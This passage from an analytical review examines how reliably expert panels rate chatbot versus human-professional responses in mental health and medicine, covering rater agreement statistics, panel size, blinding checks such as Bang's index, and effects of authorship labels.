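The pooled ICC of 0.269 means that only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between responses. Jafari and colleagues call any ICC below 0.40 poor, and every single-rater ICC was below that. The ICCs may be low partly because the responses were too alike. On severity of harm, where 5 means no foreseeable harm, the three psychiatrists' averages were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73, so few responses can have been dangerous. A set with more bad responses would probably have produced higher ICCs. But a panel that compares a good chatbot with a good therapist will have the same problem, because the responses it rates will be just as similar.

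Alpha can be negative because raters use different parts of the scale. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, although they never ranked any responses in opposite orders. Something similar happened with the boundaries scores, whose negative alpha Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. The psychiatrist whom the study calls Rater C applied a fixed standard that almost no response met, giving a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while Rater A used 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4, close to C's overall rate of 92%.

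The psychiatrists disagreed most about hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, self-harm and delusions, and least about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement by how far scores typically fell from the panel's average, which was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but fairly small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale. It is still a problem for a safety test, because the panel was least consistent on topics where a bad response could do the most damage.

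There were also signs of a halo effect. Severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, which Jafari and colleagues attribute to the raters' overall impression of risk. The rubric may have contributed, because a response with no harmful content gets a 5 on both. The correlation between empathy and boundaries was 0.90 for rater B, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. C's figure was bound to be low because C gave nearly every response the same mark for boundaries.

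### Three clinical outlooks

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A put safety first, starting with the question "could this hurt someone?", and generally gave good ratings to responses that avoided active harm, even if they had limited therapeutic use. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made someone close the chat. Rater C stressed culture and the user's circumstances. Because a chatbot has no way to identify its user, C gave high marks for boundaries only if the response reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the response wasn't presented as therapy and suggested professional help.

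Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible views of good care. The boundaries scores support this well, but the evidence elsewhere is weaker. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so we can't tell whether the scores reflect the outlook or the individual. The psychiatrists also explained their approach only after they had finished scoring.

One part of the argument also conflicts with the study's rubric. Jafari and colleagues read C's high harm scores (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood) as a sign that C saw the most danger in the responses, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. But on the printed scale, a 5 means no harm. Unless C used the scale backwards, C rated the responses safer than anyone else on the panel did and still marked them down for empathy and boundaries. Those views are reasonable together, but they don't fit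 the paper's description of C as uniformly severe.

The rubric may also have caused some of the dispute over boundaries. It gives a 2 to a response with "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when needed. Many responses probably recommended professional care and didn't overstep but had no disclaimer, a combination that no level describes. C, who focused on the missing disclaimer, could defend a 2, while A, who focused on the referral, could defend a 4.

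### Sixty thousand physician judgments

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed far more data, with 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians in HealthBench covering 29,511 cases. A case is one response checked against one of 34 criteria. They estimated that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the marks and differences between criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained by either.

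The 2.4% measures how much physicians differ in overall strictness, so a low value is good. The paper is wrong to contrast it with an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in another study, because the 2.4% is not an agreement score.

The 81.8% residual includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between responses on which they agreed, because the statistical model had no term for the case. For example, when both physicians say a response fails a criterion, that variation also enters the residual. The two parts can be roughly separated. The total variance of the marks is about 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177. Pairs of physicians split 22.5% of the time, which contributes half of 0.225, or 0.1125, about 64% of the total. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness leaves about 61 percentage points of disagreement over particular cases. The remaining 21 or so points of the residual are differences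 between responses on which the physicians agreed.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to explain why physicians disagreed on some cases and not on others, but mostly failed. Removing the marks of seven unusually inconsistent or extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed clearly. A model that predicted disagreement from features such as length and wording scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

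Missing information was one of the few factors that helped. For part of the data, other physicians had already tagged each prompt by the kind of uncertainty in it.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

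Physicians could agree on how a chatbot should handle a question that medicine has not settled, but they disagreed twice as often when they lacked facts about the patient. A plausible explanation is that raters fill in the missing facts differently. Rater B in the psychiatric study said of this process, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

Another possible explanation is that physicians disagreed about when a chatbot should ask questions, which is a dispute about standards. The HealthBench criteria on whether a response should have sought more information had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30%, and such criteria naturally go with prompts that lack context. Nobody added the missing facts to the same prompts to see whether agreement improved. The tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so even if adding those facts removed all the disagreement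 linked to the tags, most of it would remain.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

The psychiatrists in one study applied very different standards, while the physicians in HealthBench hardly differed in strictness. Overall agreement differed less than this suggests, with a kappa of 0.36 in HealthBench and a single-rater ICC of 0.269 among the psychiatrists. The two measures are roughly comparable for yes/no marks.

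The main difference is what each study counted as a rater effect. Borgohain and Mariathas measured general strictness, averaged over all criteria. A physician who is harsh on some criteria and lenient on others has an average near everyone else's, so this measure barely detects the difference. It would also have partly missed rater C, whose average over all factors was 3.64 compared with B's 3.76, although the two differed by 1.4 points on boundaries. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a separate standard for each criterion, those standards accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criterion, or roughly 8%. This is about three times the share for general strictness.

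The tasks differed as well. Physicians in HealthBench marked specific criteria as met or not met, which leaves less room for personal standards than a five-point scale. OpenAI had chosen those 34 criteria because physicians agreed that they mattered, so it had settled some disputes before the marking began, whereas the psychiatrists had to decide for themselves what good boundaries look like. One unusual rater also affects the statistics far more in a panel of three than in a panel of 186.

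Agreement varies just as widely on other panels. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians judging how chatbots handled suicide risk reached an agreement of 0.77. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), single-expert ICCs for simulated Japanese counselling were mostly 0.20 to 0.26. A new study therefore cannot assume a general level of expert agreement for its own panel.

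### How many raters are enough?

If raters' errors are random, averaging several scores cancels some of them out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the psychiatrists, r = 0.269 and k = 3 give 0.525, which matches the pooled figure in the table above. Researchers can also solve the formula for k to find how many raters they need. For a target of 0.75, k = 3(1 − r) / r, rounded up. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings, uses this rule to set the size of its panels. For the psychiatrists, the rule gives 9 raters for the pooled scores, 8 for active listening, 14 for severity of harm and 32 for boundaries.

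These numbers are much larger than those of most expert panels, which often have two or three raters per response. They are less surprising in fields that rely on ordinary volunteers. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who collect ratings of words, says that 10 to 20 raters are usually enough and suggests starting with 12, then checking reliability.

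The target of 0.75 is a convention. Jafari and colleagues call it the start of "excellent" reliability, while Ispir, Aslan and Akay (2026), in *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, call it "good". When their three dentists scored the clinical accuracy of chatbots' answers, the ICC for the average of the three scores was 0.486. Ispir and colleagues call this poor, but it would be fair on Jafari's scale.

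Averaging many raters' scores can make the result very reliable. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports on 80 trained raters who each scored the same 140 samples of speech by language learners. Any two raters' scores correlated at only about 0.40, but the average of all 80 had a reliability of about 0.98, which means that a second group of 80 similar raters would rank the samples almost identically.

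Individual raters in that study also agreed better with the consensus, at about 0.6, than with each other, because the consensus contains less random error than any one person's scores. Researchers should therefore not compare a system's agreement with a panel's average against the agreement between two panel members. The first will usually be higher even if the system is no better than a typical expert.

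### More raters or more transcripts?

A panel comparison usually requires a precise estimate of the difference between the model's average score and the professionals', rather than a precise score for each response. Random errors average out over transcripts as well as over raters, so a study with poor ICCs can still detect a difference. Ispir and colleagues found clear differences between chatbots over 33 questions, despite low agreement among their dentists.

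Suppose each side has n transcripts, k raters read each one, and the study uses m different raters in total, all of whom score both sides equally. The variance of the difference between the two averages is then roughly

2[σ²(item) + σ²(residual)/k] / n + σ²(leaning)/m

The last term covers raters' differing tendencies to favour one side over the other. General strictness cancels out because a harsh rater marks both sides down equally, but it would not if different people scored the model and the professionals. Rater A's average score for boundaries was 1.69 points higher than Rater C's. If A had scored only the chatbot and C only the therapists, the chatbot would have seemed much better.

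Adding transcripts shrinks the first term but not the second. Rater C's rule, for example, requires a reminder that the writer is an AI, which would count against nearly every chatbot reply and makes no sense for a human therapist. With three raters, that rule would make up a third of the result whether the study had 50 transcripts or 5,000. Twenty raters who each read some of the transcripts are therefore better than three who read them all, even if each transcript still gets only three readings.

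Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show that analysts can overstate the evidence for a difference if they ignore that the same people rated many items. They ran simulations based on real ratings by members of the public, mostly of offensive or unsafe text. In one comparison with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they treated ratings of different items as independent, and 0.045 when they accounted for the repeated raters. They recommend more raters per item than the usual three to five, though the ideal number ranged from one to 100 depending on the dataset and the measure. Professionals may differ from the public, but ignoring repeated raters is a statistical mistake with either group.

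Even a large panel can't settle a dispute about standards. If half of all psychiatrists share A's view of boundaries and would give a response a 4, while the other half share C's and would give it a 2, the average of 32 psychiatrists will be close to 3, and another 32 will produce nearly the same result. That average is a reliable estimate of average opinion, but no psychiatrist thinks the response deserves a 3. If the next study recruits mostly from one group, its average will move towards 4 or 2. The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't account for this shift, because it is based on the assumption that both panels come from the same population.

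### Is disagreement noise or information?

Researchers who average their raters' scores usually treat disagreement as noise. On this view each response has a true quality, and raters miss it by varying amounts because they are tired, distracted or unsure. Borgohain and Mariathas work partly in this tradition. They compare their analysis to a "noise audit", a term from Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, who distinguish three kinds of noise: differences in people's general strictness, differences in how particular people react to particular cases (pattern noise), and changes in the same person's judgement from one day to the next (occasion noise).

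Jafari and colleagues argue instead that the psychiatrists' differences reflect defensible beliefs about care, and that averaging erases those beliefs. On this view, averaging is a policy decision, because it gives every outlook equal weight and produces a compromise that nobody chose. Pandita and colleagues cite similar arguments about offensive language, where people from different backgrounds may have good reasons to judge the same comment differently.

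Having raters score the same response twice would help distinguish between the two views. If the disagreement is noise from one occasion to the next, raters will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, but if it comes from stable standards, they will repeat their own scores and still disagree with their colleagues. Neither of the two large studies included this test. Bologna and colleagues did, but with only six answers per physician, too few to draw conclusions. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are that inconsistent when they judge chatbots, much of the disagreement in HealthBench is noise.

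For now, the boundaries scores are the clearest case of informative disagreement. One rater gave the same mark to 332 of 360 responses and could say why, so that rater was not making random errors. For the other seven factors, and for most of HealthBench, nobody knows how much of the disagreement is noise. Jafari and colleagues go too far when they say that better measurement could not resolve the disagreement, since they tried only one rubric and one calibration session.

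### Ways to improve agreement

Narrower criteria raise experts' agreement on some qualities and lower it on others. Bologna and colleagues tested this with six physicians and 300 answers that physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had written to patients' questions. Three physicians judged each answer, scoring some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. The figures below are for Randolph's kappa, a version of kappa that calculates chance agreement from the number of categories and ignores how common each category is.

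| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges reflect two ways of combining the sentence scores. Correctness suits sentence-by-sentence scoring because a physician can check one sentence against medical knowledge. But agreement on correctness may have improved partly because most sentences in these answers were probably correct, which made agreement easy. Relevance is harder to score this way because it depends on the whole answer. Physicians agreed poorly on risks either way, perhaps because they had to notice missing warnings, which can't be found by checking individual sentences.

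Scoring an answer sentence by sentence took about 460 seconds, compared with 239 seconds for scoring it as a whole. Scoring three sentences per answer gave much the same results as scoring six, with about half the work.

The dentists in Ispir's study also agreed better on narrow items. The ICC for the average of three ratings was 0.636 on a yes/no checklist of whether patients could understand the answer, 0.709 on one of whether they could act on it, and 0.349 on a five-point scale of overall quality. The checklists covered different qualities from the overall scale, so this comparison is only suggestive.

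Splitting a criterion can also separate a question of fact from a question of values. A and C would probably agree on whether a response said it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional care. They disagree about whether a good response has to say it came from an AI. If the rubric records the two facts separately, the researchers can decide openly how much each should count, and readers who disagree can recalculate the result.

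Researchers could easily try adding context. A vignette could give the person's age, history, support and access to care, so that raters don't have to assume them. Showing half of a panel the short version and half the longer one would test the HealthBench finding directly. The model and the human professionals would need the same extra details, or the raters would judge their responses against facts the writers didn't have.

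Calibration is more controversial. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions may teach raters to conform, so that their agreement no longer reflects independent judgement. This concern is fair if the aim is to find out what psychiatrists think, but weaker if the aim is to apply a particular scale. Goldberg's raters had to match reference scores before they started, because the study needed scores on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale rather than the raters' own opinions of good therapy. The clinicians in the personality disorder study had two days of teaching and practised on ten videotaped patients. In the four pairs analysed, they agreed on at least 84% of patients for every disorder. However, they were applying official diagnostic criteria, and no such criteria exist for judging whether a chatbot's reply is good.

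Researchers should report where the remaining disagreement lies, because a single pooled figure can hide large differences. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts who judged chatbots' emotional support had a kappa of 0.80 for a quality labelled Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and only 0.40 for Endorse. Agreement can also depend on who wrote the text. The psychiatrists in Jafari's study disagreed more about boundaries in GPT-5's responses than in any other model's, so a panel may agree more or less about human replies than about a chatbot's.

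The most useful way to break down a comparison between a chatbot and professionals is by rater. If a panel of nine scores the model 0.3 points higher on average, all nine may have slightly preferred it, or five may have strongly preferred it while four preferred the professionals. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking raters to describe their clinical outlook before they start, so that readers can see whether a split follows a known difference of opinion. They also suggest having a person review the responses that divide a panel most, instead of giving those responses a middling score.

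## Can raters be kept from knowing which text came from a machine?

Raters who agree closely on a reply may still have marked it down because it sounded like a chatbot. Blinding prevents this only if raters cannot tell from the writing whether a machine wrote it.

### Who can be blinded

Blinding the raters keeps them from scoring the author instead of the text, but a "blinded" study may have blinded only one of several groups. Even blinded raters often know that a machine wrote some of the texts, so they may read each one wondering whether it did. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026) hid the use of AI altogether by telling the three expert raters that trainees had written the treatment plans. The study compared plans by GPT-5 and by specialists for simulated patients preoccupied with slight or imagined flaws in their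 appearance. Each plan listed ten increasingly difficult situations for the patient to face.

When patients interact live with an AI, blinding them keeps their hopes for AI, or distrust of it, from affecting how they respond to treatment. But this is hard to do ethically, because researchers would have to hide from people in distress that they are talking to a machine.

Researchers can keep the professionals who write the human baseline from knowing that they are competing with AI. Jonathan's specialists didn't know, but the therapists in *When ELIZA meets therapists* did. The researchers considered this a more stringent test. Therapists who know about the competition may take more care than they would with an ordinary client, which could make the human baseline better than everyday practice.

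Blinding the analyst protects against choices that favour the side the analyst hopes will win, such as which data to exclude. In the couples-therapy study, the analyst worked with two groups coded 0 and 1 and didn't know which was ChatGPT.

### Cues that survive the removal of names

Length is often the most obvious cue. ChatGPT's replies about couples were 1.9 times as long as the therapists'. In the 103 sessions covered by *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy*, the AI therapists used more words in fewer turns than the human therapists and had a more positive tone.

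Formatting can also reveal that a model wrote a text. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) therefore deleted bullet points from GPT-4's answers before clinicians read them. Some models in *GDPval* also had recognisable styles.

Stock phrases and polish are harder to remove. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to judge replies to patients and guess who wrote them. They often took informal, uneven or poorly structured writing as a sign of a human author. They described the model's replies as polished but generic, and sometimes too empathetic.

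In a live chat, response speed is another cue. Lamm's therapists took a median of 18 minutes to write each reply, while a model can produce a similar text in seconds. Researchers who want to blind a live comparison therefore have to delay the model's messages.

The expertise that qualifies someone for a panel may also help them recognise these cues. In the 103 simulated sessions, raters with experience of therapy could reliably detect the AI, and they disliked it. Inexperienced raters couldn't detect it and preferred it to the human therapists.

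But experts can't always tell which text a machine wrote. The 43 licensed clinicians in Franke Föyen's study identified the author correctly only 45% of the time, no better than chance. They read answers to letters in a newspaper advice column, and the researchers had told GPT-4 to imitate the column's style and given it 20 earlier columns to draw on. A full session gives raters far more material from which to recognise a model. In *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, raters couldn't tell whether an AI or a psychologist had adapted short therapy texts for another culture.

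### How labels change scores

The clearest way to find out whether a suspected author affects the score is to change the label and leave the text alone. Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain did this with 84 graduate students of clinical psychology, all of whom had completed three to six months of clinical internship. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, the students read three excerpts from real therapy sessions and three that a customised ChatGPT-4 had generated. They rated each from 1 to 5 for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness, in three phases:

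| Phase | What the students knew | Which text scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the source | ChatGPT's |
| 2 | False labels, with the sources swapped | ChatGPT's, labelled as human |
| 3 | True labels | The human therapists' |

The winner changed between the second and third phases even though the texts stayed the same. However, the phases came in a fixed order, and by the third the students had learned that the earlier labels were false. They could probably also tell what the researchers were studying. A stronger design would randomly assign each person one combination of text and label, as a six-arm trial has done.

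Dolan gives the direction of these differences but not their size. *Revealing the source* (Jain, Pareek and Carlbring, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, reports effect sizes. In that study, 140 participants, many of them psychology students, rated replies to ten personal problems. ChatGPT had written half of the replies and master's students in clinical psychology the other half, but the participants believed human counsellors had written them all. They rated ChatGPT's replies higher for authenticity, professionalism and practicality. Six months later, 111 of the participants rated the same replies with the true sources shown.

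The human replies now scored 0.42 to 0.57 standard deviations higher than before on all three qualities, and ChatGPT's scores barely changed. With the labels on, the human replies scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than ChatGPT's for authenticity (37.7 against 34.9 out of 50), with no significant difference on the other two qualities.

The rise in ratings for the human replies is odd, since the participants had believed from the start that humans wrote them. Perhaps knowing about the AI replies made the human ones seem more valuable by contrast. Or perhaps ratings rose generally over the six months, and the AI label cancelled the rise for ChatGPT. Jain and colleagues didn't have a group rate the replies again without labels, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

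Raters who aren't told who wrote a text may still guess. In Franke Föyen's study, clinicians gave answers an average of 4.12 out of 5 for emotional empathy when they thought an expert had written them, and 2.42 when they thought it was AI. For scientific quality, the averages were 3.75 and 2.93. Scores differed much less by true author, with GPT-4 averaging 3.45 for emotional empathy and the experts 3.05.

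Prejudice doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap of 1.7 points. The raters formed their own beliefs about who wrote each answer, and a low opinion of an answer may have led them to guess that a machine wrote it. A clinician might, for example, take coldness as a sign of a machine. Jonathan and colleagues suspect that their raters used perceived quality in this way. The experiments with assigned labels show that beliefs can change scores, but blinded studies alone can't show by how much.

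### Thirteen therapists and ChatGPT

*When ELIZA meets therapists* is a useful test of how far such beliefs can distort a comparison. The lead author wrote 18 vignettes about couples. Fifteen therapists agreed to take part and 13 did, nine of them with a background in couple therapy. They worked in two groups, and each group had a month to answer nine vignettes. Each group then voted for the other group's replies that it thought most likely to pass as human and to score well on the study's scale.

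ChatGPT-4 received a long prompt that defined the qualities of a good reply and announced a competition with therapists. Like the therapists, it produced several candidates, and eight members of the research team voted for the best. The study therefore compared selected replies from both sides, which do not show what a typical therapist or a single run of ChatGPT would produce.

The raters were 830 adults sampled to represent the US population. For each vignette, they saw either the therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, at random, and guessed which of the two had written it. They also rated the reply on five statements, such as whether it was caring and understanding, for a total score between 5 and 35. ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the therapists 26.1. The paper reports this as a very large effect, d = 1.63, but that is almost exactly the difference in raw points. A true d divides the difference by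 the standard deviation of the scores, and would probably be much smaller here.

Raters correctly identified 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's. Both averages are close to chance, but the results for single vignettes varied widely. For one vignette, 78% of raters recognised the therapist's reply as human, while for another only 33% did. Roughly 400 people judged each reply, too many for luck to explain these results. The raters evidently shared some ideas about how machines write, which were wrong about as often as they were right.

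Their guesses went with large differences in score:

| True author | Rater thought a therapist wrote it | Rater thought ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| Therapist | 28.8 | 22.7 |

On average, replies that raters attributed to a therapist scored 5.7 points higher than those they attributed to ChatGPT. That is more than three times the gap in scores between replies therapists actually wrote and those ChatGPT wrote.

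Even so, these beliefs can't have changed the comparison much. Raters thought a human had written 56% of the therapists' replies and 49% of ChatGPT's, a difference of 7 percentage points. If believing in a human author really added 5.7 points to a score, the therapists gained only about 0.4 points over ChatGPT (0.07 × 5.7). Without that advantage, ChatGPT would have won by slightly more, so the public's distrust of machines can't explain its win.

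When raters guess the author at close to chance, they can't tell which texts came from a machine, but the texts may still differ in ways that affect the scores. Length might be one such difference. A rater who likes detailed replies will score long ones higher without knowing who wrote them.

The researchers explored this with software that estimated each reply's empathy and connection. ChatGPT led on both, but adjusting for length and for the number of nouns, verbs and other word types reduced its lead from 0.75 to 0.25 standard deviations in empathy and from 1.00 to 0.83 in connection. Neither adjusted lead was reliably above zero. These estimates are very rough because there were only 36 replies, and the researchers didn't repeat the adjustment on the human ratings. Length may plausibly explain part of ChatGPT's lead, but this hasn't been shown.

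### Testing the blind with Bang's index

Many researchers remove the names and never check whether that was enough. In *Algorithmic Reflectivity in Large Language Models*, five psychiatrists rated psychological profiles without being told who or what had written them. The researchers didn't ask the psychiatrists to guess the source, and they acknowledge that the style may have influenced what the psychiatrists assumed about it.

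The simplest check is to ask raters who they think wrote each text, with "don't know" as an option. Bang's blinding index, which comes from clinical trials, summarises the answers separately for each source:

Bang's index = (correct − incorrect) / all answers, including "don't know"

Suppose raters give 100 answers about a chatbot's replies, and 60 are correct, 25 are wrong and 15 are "don't know". The index is (60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35. It is 1 if every answer is correct, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if every answer is wrong. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list two rules of thumb that count blinding as successful if the index is within 0.2 or, less strictly, 0.3 of zero. The example fails both, but the researchers call these cutoffs ad hoc and advise relying more on the estimate and its confidence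 interval.

"Don't know" answers pull the index towards zero. If 15 raters guess correctly and 85 say they don't know, the index is 0.15 and the blinding counts as successful, although everyone who guessed was right. Researchers should report the numbers of correct, incorrect and "don't know" answers. If raters are required to guess, the index stays about the same when the unsure ones guess at random, and rises when their guesses tend to be right.

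A single index can also mislead if raters favour one answer. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises Bang's index for assuming that, under perfect blinding, people choose both answers equally often. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give the example of an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly. Their index was 1, which looks like a complete failure of blinding. But 19 of the 21 patients who had sham acupuncture also thought theirs was real, for an index of −0.81. Most patients in both groups believed they had received the real treatment.

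The remedy is to subtract the share of model texts that raters call human from the share of human texts that they call human. The difference is 0 if raters can't tell the sources apart, whichever answer they favour. In the couples-therapy study, it was the 7 percentage points used above. Multiplying the difference by the effect of a label on the score gives a rough estimate of how much a failed blind could bias the comparison.

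Blinding has worked well in some medical trials of AI. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists reviewed initial readings of heart scans and guessed whether AI or a sonographer had made them. They were right for 32% of scans, wrong for 24% and unsure for 43%, and the blinding index was below 0.1 for both sources. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed diagnostic material from AI or junior colleagues and were no better at identifying the source, with indices of 0.007 and about −0.03. A scan reading probably reveals less about its author than a paragraph of advice does.

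### Clinicians and replies in online therapy

Lamm and colleagues tested their blinding on the kind of text therapists write in internet-based CBT. Patients in this treatment work through exercises online, and therapists support them, largely by written message. The researchers preregistered their plan and wrote messages from fictitious patients with functional somatic disorder, which involves persistent, disabling physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. The final survey included five messages.

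Four psychologists from a Danish treatment programme wrote the human replies and had up to 30 minutes for each. The other replies came from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from 2024 that a hospital can run on its own computers to protect patients' data. The researchers gave it the same summary of the programme and used its first answer each time. These first answers are a fairer sample of a model's ordinary work than the hand-picked replies in the couples-therapy study, although five replies is a small sample.

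The 54 raters were 36 psychologists and 18 doctors, with 12 years of clinical experience on average. They scored each reply from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Model | Therapists | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 | 0.04 (−0.13 to 0.21) |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 | −0.08 (−0.24 to 0.08) |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 | 0.22 (0.08 to 0.37) |
| Protocol adherence | 4.13 | 4.13 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.14) |

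The model also scored slightly higher for professionalism (4.25 against 4.11), but only the difference in empathy was clearly more than chance.

Clinicians correctly identified the author of 79% of the therapists' replies and 63% of the model's, although Lamm and colleagues had predicted that they would be unable to. There was no "don't know" option, so Bang's index is the proportion of right answers minus the proportion of wrong ones. Calculated before rounding, it is 0.57 for the therapists' replies, which fails both rules of thumb, and 0.25 for the model's, which fails the stricter one. A habit of answering "human" can't explain this, because clinicians called 79% of the therapists' replies human and only 37% of the model's. That difference is 41 percentage points before rounding, compared with 7 in the couples-therapy study.

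With a difference that large, even a modest prejudice would affect the result. If raters gave half a point more when they believed the author was human, the therapists would have gained about 0.2 points (0.41 × 0.5), roughly the size of the largest difference in the table. The near-tie on overall quality could therefore hide a small lead for the model, or a lead for the therapists if these clinicians instead favoured AI. Lamm and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and didn't measure attitudes to AI, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

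Parts of the study's design may have helped raters identify who wrote each reply. The psychologists wrote in Danish, and a translator kept their errors and idioms as far as possible, whereas the model wrote directly in English. Of the 54 raters, 33 were from Denmark and may have recognised Danish turns of phrase. All four psychologists were also raters. The researchers excluded each psychologist's scores for their own replies and the matching model replies, but the psychologists could still have recognised a colleague's writing. The survey asked about authorship as raters scored each reply, so they had reason to look for the machine throughout.

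Jonathan and colleagues avoided this last problem by asking raters to guess only after they had finished all the scoring. Each rater saw 18 pairs of plans, one by GPT-5 and one by a specialist. The raters correctly identified GPT-5's plan in 17 of 54 attempts (31.5%), below the 50% expected by chance. In the team's earlier study of GPT-4, which used plans for obsessive-compulsive disorder, raters were right 67% to 94% of the time.

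The newer result is weaker evidence that blinding worked than it first appears, because one of the three raters was wrong about which plan was GPT-5's in 17 of 18 attempts. Someone guessing would be wrong about nine times. This rater may have seen a consistent difference between the plans and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or may have kept choosing the lower plan on the screen, since GPT-5's was always at the top. Shuffling the positions would have ruled out the second explanation. The other two raters together were right in 16 of 36 attempts, which is consistent with guessing.

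### Rewriting the texts or revealing the source

When style reveals whether a person or a machine wrote a text, researchers could have an editor or a language model rewrite every text in one style. This would make the source harder to identify, but raters would no longer be judging what the therapist or the chatbot wrote. The raters in Lamm's study praised the therapists for balancing empathy with challenge and criticised the model for excessive empathy. Evening out the tone could remove both that strength and that fault. If a language model did the rewriting, the human baseline would also become partly machine-written.

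A simpler option than rewriting the texts is to ask both sides for plain text of a set length, as Lamm and colleagues did. Both sides exceeded the limit of 1,200 characters, but their median lengths were similar (1,587 for the therapists and 1,674 for the model), so length revealed little. Researchers who do rewrite the texts could show the originals to half of the panel and the rewrites to the other half. If the model scores higher in both halves, its style can't be the whole explanation. If it scores higher only with the originals, readers have to decide whether that style is part of good care or merely decoration.

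Some researchers question whether raters should be kept from knowing the source. Patients will often know that they are using a chatbot, and Jain told Dolan that "we should treat transparency and expectations as part of the intervention, not an afterthought". On this view, a blinded panel rates text under conditions that often differ from those in which patients will read it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people generally felt better supported by AI replies than by human ones, but felt equally heard and understood by both when the replies were accurately labelled. A developer who quoted only the unlabelled result would overstate how users are likely to feel.

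This is a good argument for showing labels to patients, but a weaker one for showing them to an expert panel. Clinicians' reactions to an AI label may reflect worries about their profession that patients don't share. Which label is realistic also depends on the product. Lamm and colleagues have in mind a tool that drafts replies for a therapist to edit and send. The therapist would know that a machine wrote the draft, but the patient might see only the therapist's name. A panel can cover both situations if researchers randomly choose which raters see the true source and report the two groups' scores separately.

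## Did the human professionals face the same task as the model?

Even a perfectly blinded panel may be comparing work produced in very different circumstances. If doctors typed their replies between appointments and the model could write a full page, raters may have good reason to prefer the model's replies, but the scores will partly reflect how much time the doctors had.

### How unequal conditions bias the result

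| Response condition | Common difference | Side it usually favours |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Professionals fit the task around other work | Model |
| Expected length | Nobody sets a length, and models write more by default | Model, if raters reward detail |
| Medium | Professionals who normally talk to people have to type | Model |
| Information | Both sides get a short text, without records, an examination or follow-up questions | Model |
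| Tools | One side has better search or reference tools | The side with the tools |
| Pay | Professionals volunteer or earn the same whatever they write | Model |
| Knowledge of being judged | Professionals know that they are in a contest | Professionals |

The directions are rules of thumb. Typing, for example, handicaps only people who don't normally work that way. The physicians in a study of Google's medical chatbot AMIE and the therapists in the Limbic trial typed conversations they would usually have aloud. The psychologists in the study by Lamm and colleagues worked in an online programme where therapists mostly write to patients. They typically finished well within their time limit, so time pressure probably didn't hold them back either.

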